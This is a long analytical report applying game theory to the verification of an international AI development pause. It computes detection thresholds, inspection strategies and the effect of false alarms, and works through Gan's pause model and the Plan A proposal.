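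The test deters only players who deviate in the same way from the start, because a long record of good conduct gives a player room to cheat. For example, a simple likelihood-ratio test on the continuous readings, with the chance of a false alarm capped at 5% however long the test runs, takes eight months on average to catch a side that violates from the first day. A side that complies for a year first can expect to violate for 20 months before the alarm (own arithmetic).

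Capitaine and colleagues also analyse a batch version, which tests each block of rounds separately, without using data from earlier blocks. It deters every kind of deviation up to a small tolerance, but with probability one it eventually triggers punishment of someone who complied. An AI pause can still work if the false alarm is likely to come after the pause has served its purpose. For powers that already suspect each other, a test that doesn't count past good behaviour is safer, since a planned violation would probably start after a period of compliance.

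### Timing a limited number of inspections

Inspection games model cases where each inspection is costly and the agreement allows only a few, so monitoring is neither continuous nor on a schedule. Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler worked on these games in the 1960s, when American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over how many test-ban inspections to allow each year. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty later extended the theory.

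In a simple version, the inspector has three inspections to use in twelve months. The other side needs one month to commit a violation, sees when each inspection happens, and is caught if an inspection falls in that month. If the inspector visits every fourth month, the violator acts just after a visit and is never caught. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect each month with a probability equal to the inspections left divided by the months left, which is one quarter in the first month. The violator then faces a 25% risk however it times the violation (own arithmetic).

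A fixed schedule is better than a random one for detecting long violations. Visits every four months catch any violation that lasts at least four months, whereas three visits a year in randomly chosen months catch a four-month violation at most about 75% of the time (own calculation). An agreement could combine a few fixed visits with a few unannounced ones.

Maschler showed that the inspector can gain by announcing its random inspection plan in advance, because the plan deters only if the other side believes it. Avenhaus and Canty studied inspections in which the violator's gain depends on how long the violation goes unnoticed. Their model fits a technological race better than one that simply counts the violations caught.

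Few inspections may be enough. With g = 5, r = 0.1 and no false alarms, the continuous threshold is 0.5 detections a year, or one unannounced inspection every two years (own arithmetic). This assumes that inspectors know where to look and that they find whatever is there. They would not know where to look for a secret data centre, so the ability to find undeclared sites matters more than the inspection quota.

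### Findings that only one side can see

All these calculations assume public findings, but a government often can't show what its own intelligence has found without exposing its sources.

In the second round of Wolitzky's two-round game, each side gets 3 if both choose the good outcome, 1 if both choose the poor one, and nothing if their choices differ. A side that has seen a suspicious sign therefore gains by choosing the poor outcome only if it thinks the other side is at least 75% likely to do the same (own arithmetic). A private sign rarely justifies that much confidence. Restraint survives if the two sides' signals are strongly correlated, so that each can infer what the other has seen, but breaks down if the signals are unrelated, for the reason given earlier.

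Theorists have found ways around this. A side can respond to private signals with probabilities that leave its rival indifferent between restraining and racing, so neither needs to guess what the other has seen. Wolitzky notes that such strategies are fragile, because a small unrelated preference could sway an indifferent player. A government also seems unlikely to race with a calculated probability because of evidence it regards as noise.

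Public communication is more practical. If the sides report their signals openly and the agreement responds to those reports, the analysis is similar to the public case. Each side still needs a reason to report honestly, and a side that violates the agreement can also falsify its report. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound is tighter when a mediator must rely on players' reports about themselves, so a company's or government's own declarations are less useful than measurements it cannot alter.

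National intelligence can still help if inspectors use it to decide where to look. A challenge inspection turns one side's suspicion into a finding that both must accept, and the accuser need not reveal what prompted it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) outlines a similar arrangement for the United States and China. A jointly run secretariat would receive authenticated records of chip use, compare them with inventories and request access when it found signs of a breach. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant violation.

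### What openness costs

The access that makes findings public may also expose weaknesses that an enemy could use in a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Neither side trusts an agreement without enough access to be sure the other is complying, but a state may prefer an arms race to granting that much access. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe adds that the problem is worst for a technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which is found throughout the economy.

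The security loss from monitoring access raises the detection probability needed to sustain restraint. Let K be this loss per period. A violator bears it too, because its declared sites stay open, so the gain from violating remains B − W. The value of restraint falls to W − N − K, and the temptation ratio g rises to (B − W)/(W − N − K). If W − N and B − W are both 1, a K of 0.5 raises g from 1 to 2, and a K of 0.8 raises it to 5. At δ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the required detection probability rises from 0.21 to 0.37 and 0.86, respectively (own arithmetic). More access is worthwhile only if it raises the actual detection probability by more than it raises the required one.

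Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the trade-off but think an agreement on superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) could hold despite it. They expect a race to bring such grave risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power that states would tolerate a high risk of exposure to avoid it. In the threshold, a very large W − N makes any given K unimportant. They also expect little exposure, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and states could keep military systems out of the buildings that inspectors visit.

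The argument about value is the stronger of the two, though it rests on the assumption that governments share this view of the danger. Katzke and Futerman treat the situation as a trust dilemma, in which W exceeds B and monitoring is needed only for reassurance. A side should restrain if it thinks the chance that the other will restrain is at least (N − S)/[(N − S) + (W − B)], where N − S is the loss from being the only one to restrain and W − B is the loss from violating when the other side restrains. This threshold is 10% if W − B is nine times N − S, and 50% if the two losses are equal (own arithmetic). But Katzke and Futerman also assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which makes N − S very large, so the required confidence may not be low.

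Katzke and Futerman's case for limited exposure is weaker. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable, and they concede that distributed training or more efficient algorithms would make a superintelligence project harder to identify. Daley notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Monitors who check whether a training run stayed below a limit might also learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

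Daley's main claim is that verification problems contribute to one another, so fixing one can worsen another. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access. Better analysis adds to the problem, because software that can detect a prohibited run can also be used to draw conclusions from data that looks harmless. He notes that a government must consider what an adversary could infer from stored records with future systems as well as present ones.

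Such a loop does not have to end in failure. Suppose that the security cost K grows in proportion to the detection probability q, and that complete detection would cancel the agreement's entire value, so K = q(W − N). At δ = 0.9 without false alarms, the threshold becomes q(1 − q) ≥ g/9. For g = 1, the loop settles quickly, and the required q rises only from 0.11 to 0.13. For g = 3, a q of 0.33 would be enough without the security cost, but with it no level of detection works, because q(1 − q) never exceeds 0.25 (own arithmetic). Daley's warning is therefore decisive only when the temptation is strong.

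His proposed remedy, "filterability", amounts to lowering K for a given q. Monitoring channels should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the channels collected, kept and passed on. He cites work that measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but regards it as conjecture that this could work for frontier computing against a hostile state.

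He also cautions that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied. None of the thresholds so far captures that failure, because they all assume that the other side can still respond after detection.

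## When one undetected violation could decide the race

With AI, a state may have no chance to respond to a rival's violation, because the first state to reach a decisive capability might end the contest. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes two people who draw this conclusion. The commentator Hunter Ash contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a state can build without using and a rival can answer in kind. In Ash's view, building a decisive AI system is the same act as using it, so a state that finds out afterwards cannot retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because states could break out of it too easily.

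### A race that may end in any round

The RAND model partly addresses this problem. In each round of its repeated version, two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. AGI arrives in each round with probability h, and the game ends when it does. The country that gets AGI first gains A more than the other. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If one stays at baseline while its rival accelerates, it has a chance x of being first, where x is below one half. If AGI arrives in a round when either country accelerated, both suffer a harm H, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

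Restraint here means staying at baseline development. In each round without AGI, a country earns interim returns from ordinary progress: W₀ if both countries stay at baseline, B₀ if it accelerates alone, and N₀ if both accelerate.

If each country has to pick one pace and keep it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

h[(½ − x)A − H] < (1 − h)(W₀ − B₀).

When AGI is unlikely in any one round, this comes close to requiring that W₀ exceed B₀, so restraint would have to pay better than accelerating alone even before AGI arrives. The condition is much weaker if the countries can respond to what happened earlier. Abraham and colleagues assume the permanent trigger strategy, and their condition, in this notation, becomes

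**H + [(1 − h)/h](W₀ − N₀) > h(½ − x)A + (1 − h)(B₀ − N₀).**

The left side is how much more mutual restraint is worth than mutual racing from now until AGI arrives. It consists of the harm avoided and the better interim returns over the (1 − h)/h rounds that pass, on average, before AGI. The right side is how much more a country gains in the one round when it accelerates alone than it would under mutual racing. When h is small enough, W₀ only has to exceed N₀.

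Suppose x = 0.2, H = 1, W₀ = 1, B₀ = 2 and N₀ = 0. With A = 10, restraint holds if the chance of AGI is below 41% per round. With A = 100 the limit is 16%, and with A = 1,000 it is about 5% (own arithmetic). Even a very large prize doesn't rule out restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive during the single round in which only the violator is racing.

This result depends on each country seeing what the other did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that punishment works only if countries can detect a violation, but their model doesn't include a probability of detection. If a violation triggers the race only with probability q, then at h = 10%, q must be at least 0.12 for restraint to hold when A = 10, and at least 0.42 when A = 100. Once A exceeds about 270, restraint fails even if detection is certain (own arithmetic).

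The model also keeps h fixed whatever the countries do. Accelerating changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives, so a violator can only hope that AGI arrives in the round when the violator is ahead. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed probability as a limitation. A fixed h leaves out the possibility that one side could decide to finish the race, which worries Ash and Aschenbrenner.

### The threshold for a decisive violation

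Suppose that a violation wins the contest unless the rival detects it within the response window w. The payoffs W, B and N now cover the whole contest instead of a single period. If the rival gets an alarm in time, it races too, and the violator gets N. This threat is credible only if racing is then better for the rival than continued restraint, which Gan assumes in his model of a pause.

A violation goes unnoticed with probability 1 − q and brings B. Otherwise it brings N. Compliance is at least as good if

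W ≥ (1 − q)B + qN.

Solving for q gives q ≥ (B − W)/(B − N), or

**q ≥ g/(1 + g).**

The fraction g/(1 + g) was also the smallest δ under perfect monitoring, because both calculations find how much weight the bad outcome N must have, relative to B, to cancel the temptation. Here that weight comes from the chance of being caught, rather than from caring about the future.

False alarms reduce the value of compliance to (1 − f)W + fN, and the threshold becomes

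**q ≥ (g + f)/(1 + g).**

| Temptation ratio, g | No false alarms | f = 0.05 | f = 0.2 | Period-by-period threshold, δ = 0.9, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% | 60% | 11% |
| 5 | 83% | 84% | 87% | 56% |
| 9 | 90% | 90.5% | 92% | 100% |
| 99 | 99% | 99.05% | 99.2% | none suffices |

(Own arithmetic.)

The decisive-violation threshold stays below 100% for any finite prize because a timely alarm takes away the whole gain. A side certain to be caught would get N instead of W, so it would not violate however large B was. In the period-by-period game, by contrast, the violator always keeps B for one period, so even certain detection can fail to deter.

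When the temptation ratio g is large, deterrence requires very accurate monitoring. The chance of missing a violation can be at most 1/(1 + g), which is one in ten at g = 9 and one in a hundred at g = 99. The ratio is also likely to be larger here than in the period-by-period game, because B is now the value of winning the whole race rather than the gain from being ahead for one period.

At g = 9, raising f by one percentage point raises the required q by only a tenth of a point, compared with ten points in the period-by-period game. But the tolerable miss rate is already small, and false alarms reduce it in proportion to f. At g = 9, an f of 20% cuts it from 10% to 8%.

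False alarms also accumulate. Suppose a pause lasts five years, the response window is six months, and all the benefits of restraint come at the end. The pause then has to survive ten windows. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it has about a 60% chance of surviving, so a side deciding at the start whether to violate has less to lose. The required q rises from 50% to 70% at g = 1 and from 90% to 94% at g = 9 (own arithmetic).

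### When the alarm comes too late

Only alarms within the response window count towards q. If alarms arrive at rate μ during a violation, the chance of at least one within the window is 1 − e^(−μw), and the threshold becomes

μ ≥ ln(1 + g)/w.

For restraint to hold with a window of 12 months, the average time to detection can be at most 17 months at g = 1, about five months at g = 9 and two and a half months at g = 99 (own arithmetic). Halving the window halves these limits, so a shorter window can tighten the monitoring requirement as much as a far larger prize. The window may also shrink during a pause as computing power grows, an effect central to Gan's model.

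Confirming an alarm and acting on it must also happen within the same window. If analysts and diplomats need four of the 12 months, the average detection time at g = 9 has to fall from about five months to three and a half. If they need all 12, q is zero even if the system eventually finds every violation.

The threshold also assumes that a violator caught in time keeps nothing. In reality it would probably keep trained models, research results and experienced staff. Let a be the share of the advantage B − N that it keeps after a timely alarm. The threshold is then

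**q ≥ g/[(1 + g)(1 − a)],**

and it exceeds 1 as soon as a is larger than 1/(1 + g). At g = 1, a violator that keeps a fifth of the advantage raises the required q from 50% to 62.5%. At g = 9, if it keeps more than a tenth, no detector can deter it (own arithmetic). The guarantee that some level of detection is enough for any finite prize therefore holds only if the response removes the whole gain. For a large prize, an agreement would need rules for what happens to a model trained in violation, such as deleting it under inspection, as well as means of finding it.

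A harsher response to violations lowers the required q. If a caught violator loses ten times W − N on top of the return to racing, the required q at g = 9 falls from 90% to 45% (own arithmetic). Katzke and Futerman argue that the prospect of war might be enough to enforce restraint, because a state would see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its survival and might attack. But the threat of war deters a violator only if it believes its rival would rather fight than fall behind, and it might doubt that.

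### Does a race that must end rule out restraint?

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, another LessWrong post from 2026, makes the most general argument against an agreement. According to the post, every proposal for a coordinated pause relies on the Folk Theorem, the result that patient players of a repeated game can sustain cooperation. Superintelligence would create an "absorbing" state, which the game can never leave. The post claims that the theorem requires a positive probability that the game continues forever. Because the chance of someone reaching the absorbing state in a given period isn't shrinking, the probability of the game continuing forever is zero, and the theorem fails.

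The theorem requires enough expected future at each date, not an endless game. Any constant chance of ending makes the end certain. If the contest has a 10% chance of ending each year, the chance that it is still open after 50 years is about half a percent. That 10% limits δ to at most 0.9, but under perfect monitoring a δ of 0.9 can sustain restraint for any g up to 9 (own arithmetic). In Abraham and colleagues' model, too, AGI is certain to arrive eventually and restraint can still be an equilibrium.

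A rising chance that the race will end is a more serious problem. If both sides know that δ will one day fall below g/(1 + g) and stay there, restraint will fail then, and because both sides expect this, it can fail earlier. The post gives growing computing power, new entrants and better AI as reasons to expect a rise. But while both powers keep to a pause, only outsiders could reach the decisive capability, so the chance of the race ending should be lower than if both were racing.

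A footnote in the post concedes that the Folk Theorem can accommodate random endings and makes the stronger argument that the game would end because a player chose to win. Neither the period-by-period thresholds nor Abraham and colleagues' model includes this choice. The decisive-violation threshold does, and under it restraint can still hold if q is at least g/(1 + g) and the response removes the gain. The argument that restraint is impossible therefore depends on whether violations can be detected in time.

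On that question, the post makes the strong claim that ordinary software development can conceal research programmes that look exactly like permitted work, including safety research, until they cross the decisive threshold. It argues that secret nuclear programmes leak evidence that accumulates over time, but a secret AI programme would leak almost none. If that were true, an alarm would be no more likely after a violation than after compliance. Restraint would then be impossible at any g above zero, unless f were 1 (own arithmetic, setting q equal to f in the threshold).

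The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is too strong. Some violations could look like permitted work, but others might not, and the need for disguise limits what a violator can do. How hard violations are to detect depends largely on what the agreement limits. If it limits the purpose of research, inspectors have to tell forbidden work from permitted work that looks the same, whereas if it limits computing power, they only have to find the chips and measure their use. When a reader suggested restrictions on chip factories and large data centres, the post's author agreed that these would be much easier to check than software, but objected that the decisive threshold is a level of capability, so such an agreement relies on capability continuing to depend on computing power. That objection is sound, but it concerns a narrower question than whether a pause is possible at all.

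The post also says that a pausing side must be confident that its rival's probability of violating is very close to zero, which is more than deterrence requires. In the threshold model, the rival decides whether to violate based on its own estimate of its chance of being caught. The pausing side therefore needs a system good enough that the rival expects to lose by violating, but it never has to establish that no violation is under way.

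When the probabilities are unknown, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* applies minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a side got and the best it could have got. A side that paused would regret it most if a rival secretly won an enormous prize, while a side that violated would regret it most if it were caught and suffered sanctions or strikes. The post treats the second loss as limited, so the rule favours violating.

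The result depends on which disasters are included. If a violator could lose control of its own system, the worst regret from violating might equal or exceed the worst regret from pausing, and the rule could then favour restraint. The post's author replied to a similar comment that the prize would then be a lottery, and that this makes agreement harder because a rival's work on control could be a cover for a violation. This is another reason to doubt verification, but it doesn't answer the objection to the regret calculation. The calculation also treats the rival's probability of violating as fixed, although monitoring is meant to lower it.

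### When violating endangers the violator

The possibility of losing control can change the game itself. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, so W = 0. A side that builds alone wins a prize of 1, unless it loses control of the system, which happens with probability d and is k times as bad as winning is good. If both build, each is equally likely to win or lose, and the same risk applies. This gives

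B = (1 − d) − kd and N = −kd.

B exceeds W only if d < 1/(1 + k). If loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, violating stops being worthwhile once d reaches 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. Above this threshold, the game is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%" would be right only if losing control were no worse than winning is good.

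These payoffs can also go into the decisive-violation threshold, which becomes q ≥ 1 − kd/(1 − d). It shows how the need for deterrence fades as the perceived danger grows:

| Chance of losing control, d | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 | k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 91% | 0 |
| 5% | 95% | 84% | 53% | 0 |
| 10% | 89% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0 |

(Own arithmetic. A zero means that violating doesn't pay even if it is certain to go unnoticed.)

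Monitoring still matters where the table shows zero, because each side needs some confidence that its rival is restraining. In this model, the required confidence, (N − S)/[(N − S) + (W − B)], equals (1 − d)/(kd). With k = 9 and d = 11%, just past the crossover, a side should restrain only if it is at least 90% sure that the other will. At d = 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure (own arithmetic). Katzke and Futerman's optimism about imperfect verification is therefore justified only if the danger is well above the crossover.

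Monitoring makes trust less risky because a side that gets a timely warning can still race. In the case with d = 11%, a system that gives such a warning nine times out of ten lowers the required confidence from 90% to 47%, even if the monitoring has no effect on the rival's behaviour (own arithmetic). The same detector can therefore reassure a side that fears a violation as well as deter one that is tempted to commit it.

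*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. One of two states may be ahead of the other, and neither knows how hard superintelligence is to build. A state that races takes a 15% risk of catastrophe, while one that pauses takes none but is less likely to win. Pausing only slows a state down, because one of the two eventually wins even if both pause.

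When the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give two cut-off points. Below k = 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. With the same 15% risk, the LessWrong model puts the crossover at k = 5.7 instead of 1.6 (own arithmetic). The crossovers differ mainly because a lone violator is certain to be first in the LessWrong model, whereas a paused state may still win in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

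The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction is around 5%, and a large minority of researchers put the chance of very bad outcomes at 10% or more. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, the lower cut-off for level states would rise from 1.6 to 2.9 (own arithmetic).

Roussel and colleagues' model also contains a case they call "subversion", which better detection cannot fix. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause even if its rival races, because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe. The state behind then sees a chance to overtake it. For example, if the leader would have an 88% chance of winning on equal terms, this happens when k is between about 1.4 and 3.6 (own arithmetic). Since the leader wouldn't race in response to an alarm, even a q of 100% would not deter its rival. The leader would need a response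 it was willing to carry out, such as cutting off the rival's access to chips.

All these results depend on what each government believes about d and k, and the two may disagree. A reader of the LessWrong post noted that for an individual leader, superintelligence might mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost for ever, which would lower k. If k = 9 and one government puts d at 20% while the other puts it at 1%, the first needs only reassurance, but the second won't be deterred unless the detection probability is at least 91%. The monitoring system therefore has to be accurate enough to deter the government that sees less danger.

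Beliefs will also change during a pause, especially if it works. As another reader noted about the impossibility post, a ban that gives researchers time to make AI safer also makes cheating less dangerous. With k = 9, if d falls from 10% to 5%, the required q rises from zero to 53%, and if d falls to 1%, it rises to 91% (own arithmetic). An agreement that began with both sides afraid of the technology could need its most accurate monitoring shortly before it ends.

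## Models that put numbers on an AI pause

The calculation of the threshold for a decisive violation takes the response window as given and ignores the cost of monitoring. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead derives the window from a model of AI progress and includes the cost of monitoring for both countries. He then calculates how long a pause can last before one of them would refuse to continue. He built the model to test agreements like Plan A, the most detailed public proposal for a pause.

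### What Plan A proposes

Plan A is a year-by-year scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The forecasters who wrote it call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), one of the forecasters, Thomas Larsen, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

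The two governments reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and restart in 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the text, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres the other side can audit. Until the pause, companies keep training models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and rate.

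The forecasters estimate that the two sides could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If a government hid the other 1.5% and used it to train the most dangerous system it could, they calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and says that many on the team had different intuitions.

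### The stages of the game

Gan models a single review of the agreement, in which a leading country and a follower six months behind decide whether to continue the pause.

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each country chooses whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret, without seeing the other's choice.
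4. If only one advances, monitoring may produce a public finding at some random moment. Findings are always true.
5. If a finding arrives within the response window, the other country either restarts its own programme, which leads to a race, or keeps waiting, which concedes the advantage.

The level of monitoring is the detection rate μ, here the average number of findings per month during a violation (Gan writes it as m). The deterrence bound is the threshold for a decisive violation in its continuous form:

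**μ ≥ ln(1 + g)/w.**

The cost of monitoring does not appear in it, because both countries have already paid when they choose.

The cost matters in the first stage. If each unit of μ costs a country η, the pause is worth W − ημ to it, and it will agree only if this is at least N. The participation bound is therefore

**μ ≤ (W − N)/η.**

A pause is possible only if some detection rate satisfies both bounds for both countries. When the countries have the same payoffs, that requires a window of at least η ln(1 + g)/(W − N), which Gan calls the critical window.

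The threat to restart must also be credible, which requires N > S. In Gan's model, the control a player would recover by racing, weighted by the chance of survival, must be worth more than the added development cost and risk of catastrophe.

### A pause that deters with a 32% chance of detection

Gan builds the four payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the outcome another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race, and a country that advances alone gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe, which destroys everything, is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives

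- W = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- B = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- N = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The temptation ratio g is 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47. With a window of 12 months, deterrence needs a detection rate of 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, a finding takes 31 months on average, and the chance of one within the window is 32%. A violator therefore gets 3.2 with a probability of 68% and 1.0 otherwise. The average is 2.5, which equals the value of compliance.

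An attempted violation would thus succeed about two times in three, but the pause would still hold because neither country gains from trying. A government may not want to rely on that reasoning. For violations to succeed at most 10% of the time, μ would have to be 0.19, six times as high. Monitoring at that rate would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, while having the agreement would raise it by only 1.5. The highest rate both would accept is 0.056, at which a violation would still have a 51% chance of success (own arithmetic, with η = 27 as in the baseline).

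Paying in advance also helps the agreement. If the countries paid as they went, a finding that ended the pause would save them some of the cost, so getting caught would hurt less. If a restart saved half the cost, the required rate would rise from 0.032 to about 0.053, just below the 0.056 that both would accept. If it saved the whole cost, no rate would be enough (own arithmetic).

### Why the window shrinks

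The window is the time a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start of the pause. Its contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower covers the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. A six-month lead therefore takes 12 months to erase.

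Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause and that research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause can do its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day. The window shrinks from 12 months to 5.74, which is less than fourfold because learning from the leader is no faster than before.

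| Month of the pause | Window, months | Required findings per month | Average wait for a finding, months | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 15 | 0.70 |

(The average waits are own arithmetic. The other columns are Gan's.)

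Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would refuse. Monitoring could still deter a violation at that point, but it would cost more than the pause is worth. The actual window falls to the critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9.

An inspector who measured only the capability gap would see no change over these two years. A fixed deadline for detecting violations also becomes too lenient. A one-year deadline is adequate on the first day of the pause, but a year later a follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so detection after ten months would meet the deadline but come too late.

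In this game, a follower wins by overtaking the frozen leader, which is a strong assumption. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that advances from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause. The leader then restarts and still finishes first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. A follower's violation is decisive only if it can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, for example by using it against the leader immediately. If winning meant reaching the final stage first, the follower would have much less to gain from cheating.

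### What moves the date

The last month at which both countries would still agree depends most on the cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power. The window for agreement shrinks by the length of the response delay, which is the time the leader needs to restart after a finding.

| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
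| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | never | never | never |

The model applies only up to month 31.8, because after that the 36-month pause is scheduled to end before a violator could catch up. The figure does not mean that the agreement fails at that point.

If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the date would fall to month 10.9. The speed of AI progress itself has little effect on the date. In the baseline, full-speed development takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Doubling that to 36 months moves the date only to month 19.1.

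The size of the prize has a less obvious effect. Gan says there is no evidence for choosing the values of survival and control. If control were worth 10 instead of 4, g would rise to 1.17, the required chance of detection would rise from 32% to 54%, and the date would fall to about month 12. But if control were worth 100, the critical window would shrink to two months, because the countries would also lose far more by racing and would pay far more for monitoring (this report's arithmetic).

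In this model g can never exceed 2.33, however large the prize, so a 70% chance of detection is always enough. The cap exists because control also enters the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing. A country that complies still gets half of it, and a race puts that half at risk. The cap depends on how much more dangerous racing is than pausing. If the chances of catastrophe were 5%, 10% and 15% instead of 10%, 20% and 40%, g could reach 8.5 and the required chance of detection 89% (own arithmetic). Deterring a government that sees little danger in racing would therefore take much better monitoring than in the baseline.

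How long the pause holds also depends on the share of control the leader expects from a race. If the leader expected 60% instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the pause would hold only until month 2.9. If the leader expected 45%, it would hold until month 25.7.

An agreement could also extend the pause by requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research and verifying that they do. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe in a completed 36-month pause by 32%. In the game, that lowers the risk under mutual pausing from 10% to 6.8%, raises W to 2.6 and extends the pause to month 25.5. The pause still lasts longer as long as the added verification raises the unit cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

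This result assumes that safety research reduces only the risk of complying. Gan reasons that a violator would go back to its own programme, but it would keep what it had learned during the pause. If the same 32% cut also applied to the risks of advancing alone and of racing, B would rise to 3.5 and N to 1.4, the critical window would be 12.6 months, and the pause would fail on the first day (own arithmetic). Safety research extends an agreement only if it helps countries that keep to the limit more than those that break it.

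### Rivals of equal strength

A leader that is well ahead has time to respond because its rival must first catch up. Gan models a follower that stays six months behind but relies more on its own research. If learning from the leader supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, the window at the start is 7.6 months and the pause holds only until month 2.5. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than the countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause between these two could begin, but it would fail after about five months (own arithmetic).

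The original definition of the window doesn't work when the two sides are equally capable. A secret advance puts the violator ahead at once, so no amount of monitoring could give the other side time to respond. Gan therefore assumes that a violation is decisive only once it opens a lead of a certain size, measured in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, a pause is never possible. If the threshold is 12 months, a pause holds until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8.

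Plan A would put the two countries in roughly this position, because both raise the same ceiling at the same rate before a five-year pause. If the decisive lead is 18 months and computing power doubles every six months throughout, the window would be about one month by the end of the pause, and monitoring would have to cost about a seventh of Gan's baseline for the pause to hold (own arithmetic).

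### Whose chips the violator can use

That calculation treats every chip a country owns as available for a violation. The follower in Gan's model secretly runs its whole research programme on computing power that keeps growing. Under Plan A the auditors would notice this, since nearly all chips would be in inspected data centres, so a secret programme would have to use the hidden 1.5%.

In the same model, the square-root rule means that 1.5% of the chips gives about an eighth of the research speed. If the hidden stock does not grow, the follower needs about 33 months to catch up instead of 12, and the window stays at 33 months however late in the pause the secret programme starts. Deterrence would then need one finding every seven years on average (own arithmetic). More efficient algorithms would still shorten the window, which is one reason Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress.

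Control over chips can keep secret violations from advancing, but a government could instead expel the auditors and use all the computing power it has. Others would certainly notice, so whether this violation is worthwhile depends on their response and on how fast the accumulated computing power turns into a decisive lead. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines the danger of letting computing power build up under a deal. If AI would very probably have caused human extinction without a deal, a faster explosion of capabilities adds little to the risk. But if the risk without a deal were 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented such an explosion, the stockpile could make the risk much higher.

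Under the plan's solution, Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working. If a caught violator lost its computing power and ended up with 0 instead of N, the required chance of detection in Gan's baseline would fall from 32% to 22% (own arithmetic). The other side could also respond without starting a dangerous race.

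### When the threat to race is empty

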